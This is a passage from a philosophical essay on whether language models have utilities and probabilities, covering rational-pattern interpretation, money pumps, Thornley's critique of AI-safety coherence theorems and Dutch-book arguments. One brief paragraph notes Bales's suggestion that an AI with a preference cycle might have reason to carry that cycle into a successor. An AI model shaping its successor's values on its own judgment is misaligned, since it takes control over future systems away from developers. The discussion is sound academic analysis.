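The argument covers only isolated choices that don't fit the attributed preferences. If cycles appeared throughout the choices, premise 3 would give no reason to keep the attribution, and Davidson's point about confusion would count against keeping it.

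On a strict version of the rational-pattern account, having degrees of belief and utilities just is having preferences that a pair of such functions represents exactly, so an agent with a single cycle in its preferences has neither. The advantage of this version is that nobody has to judge how much misfit is too much. But even Goldstein, who doubts that language models have beliefs and desires, thinks it is probably too strong. Switching to a more permissive theory of choice doesn't help. Prospect theory describes how people actually weigh gains, losses and probabilities, and risk-weighted utility theory lets agents care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Both give up parts of standard expected utility theory, but according to Goldstein neither allows cycles. If some people's preferences are intransitive, as many researchers have argued, the strict version implies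 that those people have no utilities. It seems more reasonable to reject the strict version than to accept that conclusion.

### Noise and bias

Goldstein describes two kinds of misfit that the tolerant version can accept. One is maximisation plus noise, which he illustrates with an organism that in every decision has a 95% chance of maximising expected utility and a 5% chance of choosing at random. The best theory of its behaviour is that it more or less maximises. Between two options, it picks the better one 97.5% of the time, because half of its random choices are right by luck. If it went through all 124,750 pairs once, it would get about 3,100 wrong, and about half a million triples (2.4% of the total) would be cycles. A utility function can therefore be a very good attribution even when the choices contain many cycles.

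The other kind is maximisation plus specific mechanisms, in which the system maximises expected utility unless a particular bias interferes. Psychologists often explain human irrationality this way. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that researchers don't conclude from this that people can't reason about such probabilities, only that they use a different shortcut in some contexts. GPT-4o's tendency to pick "A" in close calls could be a bias of this kind.

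Researchers can test whether the choices their utility function fails to predict come from noise or bias, so they don't have to treat them all as noise. Noise should mostly disappear when they repeat the question, while a bias should recur until they remove whatever triggers it, for instance by swapping the options. They can also test what type of noise it is. Goldstein's organism makes as many mistakes between a kayak and a fall in global poverty as between a kayak and a horse, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model mistakes are most common between options of similar utility.

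The model with the kayak cycle gives the same answer every time, so variation between requests can't explain the cycle. If the cycle disappears when researchers swap the options or reword the question, a bias is a good explanation. If it persists through every such change, the model probably has no consistent preference among these three things. The ranking would still be the best explanation of its other answers.

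We risk inventing a separate bias for every misfit, which would let us reconcile any table of answers with any utility function. A bias is worth adding only if it explains many misfits or predicts new ones.

Both kinds of explanation also require that no rival explanation of the behaviour does better. Maximisation plus noise is a poor theory if another theory explains both the choices and the supposed noise. Goldstein thinks this is true of language models, because their token probabilities explain everything they output.

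### What makes one explanation better than another

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), give three criteria for a good explanation of behaviour. It should be accurate. It should have power, meaning it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently. It should also be tractable, meaning its predictions are easy to work out. How well an explanation has to do overall may depend on the alternatives.

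Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is tractable but has no explanatory power, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has this desire. Explaining why somebody bought a coffee by their desire for coffee does have explanatory power, because it predicts that they won't want another after drinking several and may want one again tomorrow. An explanation in terms of atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody can use one to predict what a friend will order.

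These criteria alone don't settle the dispute about token probabilities. Lederman and Mahowald argue that for many tasks, explaining a model's output as next-word prediction is much less tractable than explaining it in terms of beliefs and desires, even though the first explanation may be perfectly accurate. They would give a similar reply to the claim that neuroscience explains human behaviour better than desires do. Goldstein gives more weight to the fact that the token probabilities account for the failures as well as the successes.

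### Are representations too cheap?

One worry about the rational-pattern account is that some set of beliefs and desires will fit any behaviour. Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that, on one reading of Lewis, any behaviour would trivially confirm his principles of charity and rationalization. If we give a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else it could have done, the agent always maximises utility.

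Dennett's test provides a good reply. A utility function that assigns 1 to each chosen answer just restates the list of answers, so it takes as much space as the list. It also predicts nothing about pairs outside the list, so it lacks power for the same reason as the apple's desire to fall. A ranking that researchers fit to a tenth of the pairs and that correctly predicts most of the others avoids both problems.

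This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a ranking can be short and predictive and still not describe desires, as with the model that answers half-life questions correctly. The rational-pattern theorist can respond by appealing to holism. If researchers ask which substance decays faster, the same model will reverse all its answers. A desire for long half-lives explains only the first set of answers, while beliefs about half-lives and a desire to answer correctly explain both. But researchers can't tell these explanations apart by the fit to a single table of answers, so they have to ask more than one kind of question.

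### Several beliefs and utilities for the same choices

A different objection is that too many attributions fit equally well. Suppose a model is indifferent between winning a kayak if it rains tomorrow and winning one if it doesn't. It may think rain has a 50% chance and value a kayak equally in either case. Or it may think rain has a 25% chance and value a kayak three times as much when it rains. Both attributions give the two bets equal expected utility, the second because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. The theorems that give a unique probability function avoid this problem by assuming that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world, but the model's choices don't establish that assumption.

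The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the same choices can also be explained by degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. An agent who maximises expected utility with probabilities p can be described instead as having degrees of belief b = 9p + 1, which run from 1 to 10. These don't add up as probabilities do. For example, if two events can't both happen, the degree of belief that one or the other will happen is the sum of their b values minus 1. But if the agent values a gamble by adding up (b − 1)/9 times the utility of each outcome, it makes the same choices as before. Meacham and Weisberg raise this sort of objection.

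Rational-pattern theorists can accept some of this. Davidson expects that several interpretations will often do about equally well, perhaps with no objective grounds for choosing between them. That seems harmless in Zynda's example, where the two descriptions are arguably like Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is harder to accept in the kayak example, because thinking there is a 25% chance of rain and thinking there is a 50% chance are different opinions about the weather.

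Lewis replied by adding a constraint on the content of beliefs and desires. He argued that principles of fit alone allow perverse interpretations, in which strange beliefs and strange desires cancel out and leave behaviour unchanged. We should therefore prefer interpretations in terms of natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. For example, being green is more natural than being green until next year and blue afterwards, and wanting a long life is more natural than wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday. Lewis held that this preference is part of what makes an attribution correct, rather than a guess about how minds happen to work, so the natural interpretation is correct unless something in the agent's behaviour counts against it.

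Naturalness shouldn't replace testing, however. Suppose one utility function ranks a fall in poverty highly in all prompts, and another does so only in prompts under 1,000 words. If a researcher has used only short prompts, both functions fit the data, but they make different predictions about long prompts. Lewis counts how Karl would behave in situations that haven't arisen among the facts about Karl, so the researcher is missing evidence rather than facing two equally correct interpretations, and can get that evidence by asking questions in longer prompts.

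Mazeika and colleagues ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, then fit utilities as if the model takes each outcome as described. But if the model treats "you receive $500,000" as fictional, or as addressed to the user, its choice may reflect that belief as much as any value it places on money.

### Do simple systems pass too?

A spreadsheet could store a number for each of the 500 outcomes and return whichever of two outcomes has the higher number. Its answers would be complete and transitive. If coherent choices were enough for having preferences, the spreadsheet would have preferences, and its claim to them would be stronger than any human's, because human choices are less coherent.

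Lederman and Mahowald accept that quite simple creatures have beliefs and desires. On many philosophical views, spiders and fish have them, and the rational-pattern account doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence. But they don't think every system has them. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone in an hour's conversation that it has a mind, but we can predict its replies, including its mistakes, better by supposing that it works like a lookup table. They say something similar about n-gram models, which choose each word from the few words before it. We can understand directly why such a model produced a particular word, so attributing beliefs to it explains very little more.

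The spreadsheet fails for the same reason. "It returns the outcome with the higher number" is as accurate as any description of its desires and at least as easy to use. Attributing desires to it predicts nothing more, because the spreadsheet does nothing else. Dennett's own example of a simple system that passes is a chess computer that could in principle be built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. Someone who knew only the rule would have to track trillions of cells to predict the next move, while someone who assumed that the machine wants to win could often just look for the best move. A language model is closer to the chess computer than to the spreadsheet because it does many things besides answering the survey, so the case for attributing preferences to it depends on whether they explain those other things.

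### Applying the account to language models

Lederman and Mahowald think that a rational-pattern theorist already has grounds for attributing attitudes to language models. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may then say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The full explanation involves the training data and the learned weights, and nobody could use it in practice to predict these answers. It is much easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and that it has some general beliefs about professors.

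Errors don't necessarily undermine the case for attributing beliefs to a model. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it still helps us predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu contradict each other badly enough, attributing beliefs about Lu to it stops being useful, and if this happened on every subject, the model would have no beliefs at all. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think that whether a model has beliefs depends on how common and how deep its inconsistencies are. This suggests that a model could likewise have preferences about some subjects, such as poverty, and none about others, such as kayaks. Their examples mostly concern beliefs, though, and a model could have fairly stable beliefs without wanting much.

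Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They find the behaviour of coding agents suggestive because these systems break a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. But the user supplies the goal. Training, system prompts and instructions may also produce a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of one set of desires.

They think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If a slight change in a prompt makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as different means to the same end. They suggest two replies. Each session might have its own agent (Goldstein's "agent of the context"), with goals such as winning a game of chess. Alternatively, the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in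 different sessions in pursuit of it.

Either reply would preserve the attribution of beliefs and desires but weaken the fitted utility functions as evidence of an agent's preferences. If each session is a separate agent, a survey that sends every question as a fresh request collects one answer from each of thousands of agents. The resulting utility function describes what these agents have in common, and no single agent has made enough choices to reveal a ranking. If the model is trying to please the user, its choice of the fall in poverty over the kayak may only show which answer it expects the user to like.

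The session view may be easier to reconcile with surveys than this suggests. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis concedes that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", since Karl isn't the only being of his kind. If others of the same kind are relevant to interpreting Karl, then other sessions of the same network are presumably relevant to interpreting one session. We could then treat a single answer as expressing a ranking that the sessions share, provided their answers agree well enough.

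### Requiring internal representations

Many philosophers think that having a desire takes more than behaving in a certain way. For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, some internal state must also represent what the agent wants and play the right part in causing its actions. Dennett describes Fodor as expecting to find a hidden process that contains the pattern in pure form, with noise added to it, much as the program that generates the dots in Dennett's example contains perfect bars. Dennett objects that an orderly pattern can also emerge from many small processes, none of which contains it. For example, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though they aren't written down anywhere in the bird.

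The two views can disagree about models that make identical choices. Suppose one network computes a value for each outcome and picks the outcome with the higher value, while another has learned a separate choice for each pair. A representationalist could say that the first has a utility function even if a fault in the comparison step produces the kayak cycle, and that the second has none even if its choices happen to be transitive. On the rational-pattern account, if the two networks make the same choices and would also behave alike in other circumstances, either both have a utility function or neither does.

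Goldstein and Levinstein think language models are easier to assess on the representationalist view, because researchers have complete access to their internal states. They discuss a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Separate classifiers could predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, which is good evidence that the network represents the board.

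For utilities, the equivalent would be an internal state that tracks how highly the model ranks an outcome. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such states, but a representationalist would also want to know whether changing one changes the model's choices as a change in desire should. Goldstein doubts that the internal representations found so far play the role of beliefs. Human beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others, and he sees no comparable step between a language model's internal states and its output. Researchers could look for one directly by altering a model's internal utilities and observing its choices.

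## Money-pump arguments

Someone who thinks a single cycle rules out a utility function can argue that the cycle could lose the model money. Suppose the model with the kayak cycle owns the kayak and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. A trader who knows its preferences makes it three offers in turn.

| Offer | Model gives up | Model gets | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kayak | Storage account | 1 cent |
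| 2 | Storage account | Horse | 2 cents |
| 3 | Horse | Kayak | 3 cents |

The model now has its kayak back but has three cents less. The trader can start again, and after a thousand rounds the model will have paid $30 for nothing. This couldn't happen to an agent that prefers more money to less and maximises a utility function over items and money together. Every trade it accepted would raise its utility, so no series of trades could leave it with the same item and less money.

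### From Mr. S to the general argument

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave the first money-pump example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. Mr. S can become a full professor at a salary of $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when it costs him $500, but he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The head of department charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move up to full professor, then starts negotiating a price for the move back to assistant.

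The main objection to Mr. S's preferences applies even without these bribes. Davidson and his co-authors hold that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers nothing else, and Mr. S has no such option. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) discusses a less demanding rule he could use, which rejects an option only if another available option beats both it and everything it beats. The kayak, the horse and the storage account all pass this test. A kayak that costs a cent fails, because the free kayak beats both it and the horse, which is the only thing it beats. Cyclic preferences can therefore still guide some choices, including the choice not to pay for a kayak one already has.

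The certain loss is supposed to show that something is wrong with such preferences anyway. Slightly simplified, Gustafsson's argument is:

1. The agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and these preferences stay the same during the trades.
2. If it prefers one thing to another, there is some price it would pay to swap.
3. It knows which offers are coming and takes into account how it would respond to them.
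4. At each choice it considers only the options that are still open.
5. Given all this, there is a possible series of offers in which it pays for something it could have kept for free.
6. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
7. Preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.
8. Therefore, cyclic preferences are irrational.

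### Paying for every preferred swap

A model that prefers the storage account to the kayak might still refuse to pay for the swap. If it never paid for anything, nobody could profit from its cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so some price must be small enough to be worth paying. If the agent cares only about things that come in whole units, such as cents, the trader can ask for a small chance of a one-cent payment instead. The trader then makes money only some of the time but still risks nothing.

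What the agent gives up in a money pump doesn't have to be money, but it has to be something the agent cares about. Losing money isn't irrational for an agent that doesn't want more of it. A forced choice shows which outcome a language model picks, but not whether it would give anything up to get it. To pump a model, a researcher would first have to find something it reliably prefers to have more of, then check that the preferences in the cycle are strong enough for the model to give some of it up at each trade. If the model is nearly indifferent among the kayak, the horse and the storage account, it may give up very little to swap one for another.

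A money pump also requires the cyclic preferences to last throughout the trading. Davidson and colleagues note that choices happen at different times, so each of Mr. S's choices might come from a different, internally consistent ranking. They suggest treating preferences as lasting dispositions and choices as evidence for them. A model's weights stay the same between requests, which should make its dispositions fairly stable. However, a cycle that appears across separate requests may disappear within one conversation, where the model's context includes its earlier trades.

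### Agents that look ahead

The one-cent trader succeeds because the model treats each offer as if it were the last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises this as an objection, since an agent could look at the whole series of offers before responding to any. Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump isn't convincing. If the agent doesn't know what is coming, its loss may show only that the trader knows more than it does. The same would be true if a trader sent a language model each offer as a fresh request, because the model couldn't know about the others.

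An agent with foresight can use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last choice and reasoning back to the first. Suppose the trader makes the same three offers but charges a cent only for the final swap, from the horse to the kayak. The model predicts that it would accept that swap, so taking the horse at the second offer would leave it with the kayak minus a cent. It prefers the storage account to that, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between ending up with the storage account and ending up with the kayak. The model prefers the storage account, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

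Gustafsson describes a different pump, worked out with Wlodek Rabinowicz, that catches agents who reason like this. The model again owns the kayak. The trader makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the model accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep the kayak.
2. Swap the kayak for the horse.
3. Swap the kayak for the storage account.

The model would accept the third offer, because it prefers the storage account to the kayak. The second offer is in effect a choice between the horse and the storage account, and the model would take the horse. That makes the first offer a choice between the horse and the kayak minus a cent, so the model pays the cent. It could have kept the kayak for free by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't refuse them all.

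An earlier pump for agents with foresight worked only if the agents expected to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, which is a strong assumption. This pump doesn't need that assumption because the choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading immediately.

### Resolute choice

The model could escape even this pump by planning at the start to keep the kayak and then sticking to the plan when the storage account comes up. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. It conflicts with the premise that only the options still open matter. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson discusses several ways to be resolute and rejects them all as replies to the argument:

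- The agent acts against its preferences when the time comes. He considers this irrational, because those preferences are meant to cover everything it cares about.
- The agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. It then escapes by giving up the cycle, which supports the claim that the cycle was the problem.
- The agent makes itself unable to break the plan. This is an additional option that wasn't among the original choices, and it might be too expensive to use.
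- The agent cares about keeping to its plans, so getting the storage account by breaking a plan is a different outcome from simply getting the storage account. He replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it are gone.

I find no fault with the first three replies as far as they go, but the fourth is less secure.

Money-pump arguments need to restrict which differences in history make outcomes different. Some restriction is hard to avoid, since no behaviour would count as cyclic if every difference did so. But the restriction depends on a view about what it is reasonable to care about, and many people do care about keeping to their plans or not being swindled. Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision. With the restriction, the argument no longer rests on the structure of the agent's preferences alone.

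A resolute model and an exploitable one could give identical answers to isolated questions. Researchers who find a preference cycle across separate requests would have to run the trades to learn whether the model can be exploited.

### Why a certain loss would be irrational

The claim that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational is easy to accept. It is less obvious that preferences are irrational because they would lead to such a payment in a situation that may never arise. Gustafsson defends this second claim by arguing that there is "no rational luck", meaning that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on which traders it happens to meet. On this view, the chance of meeting an exploiter and the size of the loss are both irrelevant.

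Some critics object that money-pump reasoning would also count against preferring more money to less. In one example, a trader offers an agent a little more money at every step, forever, but takes it all back plus an extra cent if the agent never stops. An agent that prefers more money seems to have a reason to accept each offer, but loses money by accepting them all. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that rationality can't require an agent with foresight to accept every offer, because the agent would foresee the loss and refuse the first one. Stopping at any point means giving up a larger gain, but the agent doesn't pay for something it already had.

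### Incomplete preferences

An agent can violate completeness without having cyclic preferences. It might have no preference between three more people learning to read and three more people living to sixty, and still have none if one option improves slightly. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap.

Suppose four more people are going to learn to read. A trader offers to replace this with three more people living to sixty, and then to replace that with three more people learning to read. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with three new readers instead of four.

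Nothing forces the agent to accept both swaps, though. If it stops after one, the trader has merely exchanged one outcome for another. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore contains a pump designed to force the loss. The agent starts with four new readers, and the trader stops as soon as it accepts one of these replacements:

1. Three more people learn to read.
2. Two more people learn to read.
3. Three more people live to sixty.
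4. Two more people live to sixty.

At the last offer, the agent might go either way. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with two people living to sixty instead of three, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to three people living to sixty, so a cautious agent would accept. Because it would accept the third offer, its choice at the second is between two new readers and three people living to sixty, and again it might go either way. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with two new readers instead of three, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to three new readers. So the cautious agent accepts three new readers, although it could have kept four.

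The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every such pump by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up four new readers, it won't accept three. In the longer pump, an agent that had refused three people living to sixty wouldn't accept two, so it knows that it can refuse everything and keep its four new readers, and it no longer has a reason for caution.

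Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it looks ahead. Suppose the policy made the agent choose C even though it prefers B, because it had turned down an option A that it prefers to B. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. Turning down A could then only have led to something worse, so an agent that looks ahead would have kept A.

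The proof fails for cyclic preferences. If the model with the kayak followed the policy, it would refuse the storage account because the account is worse than the horse it had just turned down. It would keep the kayak without paying anything, but it would have to refuse the storage account, which it prefers to the kayak.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it, and accepts that it would block his money pump if rationality required it. He denies that rationality requires it, because an option that is no longer available gives the agent no reason to refuse those still available. Thornley can accept this, because he asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and a system that follows the policy avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires it. The system must remember what it turned down, which a language model can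 do within a conversation but not across separate requests.

### Arguments and theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent without a utility function is liable to certain losses. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch-book arguments are, but they constrain probabilities, not preferences. Money-pump arguments concern both preferences and losses, but they need substantive assumptions, such as that an agent ignores options it has turned down. An agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't ignore those options.

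Some narrower theorems about money pumps can be proved. Suppose an agent has a definite price, positive or negative, for moving from any outcome to any other. If no circuit of trades lets a trader make a profit, the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it would pay for every step. But an agent with a price for every pair can already compare every pair, so the theorem can't support completeness.

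Pumps for the other axioms vary in strength. A model violates independence if it prefers the kayak to the horse, but prefers a coin flip between the horse and the storage account to a flip between the kayak and the storage account. Suppose it holds a ticket for the flip with the horse, and a trader offers to leave it alone for a cent. If it refuses and the coin lands on the horse, the trader will offer to swap the horse for the kayak. The model would accept that swap, so refusing to pay would in effect give it the flip with the kayak, which it likes less. It therefore pays the cent, even though it could have kept its ticket for free by refusing both offers.

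*Money-Pump Arguments* offers only something close to a money pump for continuity, in which the agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in its chances. Its arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the representation theorem needs also assume completeness, but its argument against cycles doesn't. Someone who accepts Thornley's reply can therefore think that the kayak cycle is irrational while denying that every rational agent maximises expected utility.

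### Whether losses make agents coherent

People use money pumps to support three different conclusions: that an agent with cyclic preferences is irrational, that losses will drive it to become coherent, and that it has no utility function. An argument that the agent is irrational doesn't establish that it will become coherent, because plenty of irrational behaviour persists.

Adam Bales examines the prediction that advanced AI systems will act as if maximising expected utility because developers and competition will eliminate exploitable systems. He thinks this pressure is real but weaker than it seems. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards like this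 survive, presumably because rivals seldom exploit the cycles or because voting has other advantages.

An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing until somebody knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it and has the right things to trade. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Making a system fully consistent also takes effort that could improve it in other ways, and may be computationally infeasible if the system has a detailed picture of the world. Bales thinks it is more defensible to claim that the pressure to avoid exploitation will bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often encounter or where exploitation is a serious risk.

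It is also unclear whether an incoherent agent has any reason of its own to become coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It is then willing to buy or sell an apple at either price. By repeatedly buying at one price and selling at the other, it could lose or gain a lot of money without ever making a trade it objects to. All these amounts of money therefore seem equally good by its own standards. If so, it has no neutral standpoint from which its losses are bad, and becoming less coherent would be as good as becoming more coherent.

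This argument gives a chain of trades as much weight as a direct comparison. In a direct comparison, the model with the kayak prefers the kayak to the kayak minus a cent. If it also prefers more money to less in hundreds of other choices, then the three cents are a loss by most of its preferences. This standard is the model's own rather than a neutral one, and we can apply it as long as the incoherence is confined to a few outcomes.

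Even then, it may be unclear which of its three preferences the model should give up. Bales points out that an AI system with a cycle could have a reason to leave the cycle in a successor. For example, if the successor preferred the kayak to the storage account, it would pay for swaps that are changes for the worse by the original system's preferences.

### Vulnerability and the size of the loss

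Vulnerability to a money pump is all-or-nothing, because an agent is vulnerable if any possible series of trades would exploit it. A single preference cycle among the 20.7 million triples in a list of 500 outcomes is enough. The amount the agent loses varies with who offers which trades.

A trader who knows about the kayak cycle can charge the model up to its maximum price for each swap. If those prices are 1 cent, 5 cents and 20 cents, the model loses up to 26 cents a round. A trader who picks three outcomes at random has one chance in 20.7 million of finding the cycle. If the model lost three cents each time a trader found it, the average loss would be one cent per roughly seven million attempts. A trader can exploit a cycle that includes a fall in global poverty only if they can provide that fall.

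Gustafsson also extends the pump for agents with foresight by adding more offers, so that the agent pays over $1,000,000 at the first offer, provided that its preferences stay cyclic however much it pays. If every three offers add one cent to the price, the model has to reason back through about 300 million offers before it pays. A loss of one cent would be enough to show irrationality, but the size of the loss matters a great deal for predicting whether developers will bother to train the cycle away.

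### From exploitability to having no utility function

No utility function can exactly represent cyclic preferences, but this follows from arithmetic alone. The money pump also doesn't support the stronger claim that the model has no utilities at all, because the argument assumes that the model prefers the storage account to the kayak and more money to less. Without any preferences, the model would have no reason to accept the trades, and losing three cents wouldn't make it worse off by its own standards.

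A money pump shows that a model has no utility function only if we add a premise, such as that nothing has a utility function if a trader could exploit its preferences. The strict version of the rational-pattern account requires a utility function to represent preferences exactly, so the premise is true of cyclic preferences. But then the cycle alone rules out a utility function, and the pump is unnecessary. On the tolerant version, the premise is false because a utility function can be the best explanation of a model's choices even if a few of them form a cycle.

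An agent that is safe from exploitation doesn't necessarily have a utility function. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by following Thornley's policy, even though no utility function exactly represents its preferences.

The pump would give a tolerant interpreter more reason to doubt the attribution if it showed that the cycle in the model's preferences disrupts its other choices. A model that has lost all its money to a kayak trader can't spend any on reducing poverty, but it may still rank a fall in poverty above the other outcomes as consistently as before.

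## Dutch-book arguments and the probabilities behind expected utility

A ranking of sure outcomes doesn't depend on probabilities. If a model prefers the fall in global poverty to $500,000 and the money to a kayak, we can assign utilities in that order. Expected utility also requires probabilities, because it explains choices among gambles by how much the model values each outcome and how likely it thinks each outcome is. Dutch-book arguments concern these probabilities, and they work much like the money-pump arguments against cyclic preferences.

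### One price with two explanations

Suppose a model values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow the same as $60 in cash, and values a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry the same way. A researcher assumes that the model gives rain a probability of 0.5. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, each ticket has an expected utility of 0.5, so $60 must also have utility 0.5. The last $40 would then be worth as much to the model as the first $60, which is an odd way to value money. But a model that values every dollar equally would also value each ticket at $60 if it gave rain and dry weather a probability of 0.6 each.

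We can tell the two explanations apart by offering the second ticket to a model that has already paid $60 for the first. Together the tickets pay $100 whatever the weather, so buying the second one for $60 guarantees a $20 loss. A model with the odd utilities and a 50% probability of rain would refuse, because the gamble it already holds has a higher expected utility than a certain $20 loss. A model that prices each ticket separately, at 0.6 times the prize, would buy it.

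### De Finetti's theorem

The two tickets form the simplest Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. The agent buys one ticket that pays $100 if A is true and another that pays $100 if A is false. At $60 each, it pays $120 and collects $100. If it priced both tickets at $40 instead, a trader would buy them from it for $80 and collect $100, so the agent would again lose $20.

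Probabilities are coherent if they satisfy three axioms. They lie between 0 and 1, anything certain has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes how to exploit a violation of each axiom. For example, suppose an agent gives 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.5 to "A or B", although A and B can't both happen. A trader sells the agent a bet on A and a bet on B for $30 each, and buys a bet on "A or B" from it for $50. Each bet pays $100 if it wins. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses $10.

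Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that if an agent will buy or sell any bet at a price equal to its stated probability of winning times the prize, a trader can make a Dutch book against it whenever no probability distribution fits all its stated probabilities. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees the agent a loss if its probabilities are coherent, meaning that some distribution fits them all. Under that distribution, every bet has an expected value of zero, so any combination of bets does too, whereas a combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value. Without the converse, de Finetti's theorem would give no reason to prefer coherent probabilities, since they might be just as exploitable.

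### What is wrong with a certain loss

Dutch-book arguments are hard to defend if they rely on the certain loss to explain why incoherent probabilities are irrational. The agent may never meet a trader who knows its probabilities, and it can refuse to bet. A trader could also take the other side of every bet and give the agent a certain gain, which Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". Someone who has no idea whether the trillionth digit of pi is even might sensibly give that a probability of 0.5, although the answer is mathematically necessary and anyone who knew it could win a bet against them for certain.

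Frank Ramsey, who mentioned the possibility of such a book in 1926, seems to have had inconsistency in mind rather than the loss of money. He wrote that an incoherent agent's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The philosopher Brian Skyrms takes this to mean that the book merely illustrates an inconsistency in how the agent values things. A bet on A plus a bet on not-A is $100 under another description, yet the agent values the pair at $120 when the bets are offered separately. The agent is inconsistent whether or not anybody trades, and would be even if the trader lost money on purpose.

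The main assumption in Ramsey's reading is that the values of separate bets add up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, since losing both would mean walking home. Stating the prizes in utilities instead of dollars helps, but then the argument relies on a theory of utility as well as on the agent's beliefs. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) makes the related objection that Dutch-book arguments tie beliefs to preferences, which aren't clearly relevant to whether beliefs are justified.

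That objection matters less for our question, because anyone who attributes expected utility to a model is already claiming that its probabilities and utilities combine to produce its choices. Ramsey's argument shows that incoherent probabilities can't do this consistently.

### Should a language model's beliefs be coherent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of rationality, including coherence, don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Such a model is meant to match its training data, and because people contradict each other in that data, a model that matches it well should contradict itself too. Further training that rewards truthful answers changes this, because the model's internal states can then acquire the function of being true. That makes them candidates for beliefs,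 and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they think is true, so the connection to truth may be indirect.

They also propose reading a model's degrees of belief off its token probabilities. The model is asked "Is it the case that p?", and its degree of belief in p is the total probability of all the ways it might say yes, divided by the total probability of its saying either yes or no. If yes has probability 0.45, no has 0.30 and evasive answers have the remaining 0.25, the degree of belief in p is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. This definition doesn't guarantee that the degrees of belief in p and not-p add up to 1, because they come from two different prompts.

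Whether a coherence norm applies to a model determines whether its incoherence is a fault, but doesn't affect whether a probability function can represent its numbers. If a model assigns 0.6 to both rain and dry weather, no probability function matches those numbers, even if the model is not at fault.

### Incoherence as a quantity

De Finetti's theorem classifies probabilities only as coherent or incoherent, but assigning 0.6 to both an event and its complement seems much worse than assigning 0.501 to both. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the difference by the largest profit a trader can guarantee when the prizes of all the bets add up to at most $1. If a model assigns 0.6 to both, the trader sells it a bet on each with a 50-cent prize for 30 cents, takes in 60 cents and pays out 50. The guaranteed profit is $0.10, compared with $0.001 when both probabilities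 are 0.501.

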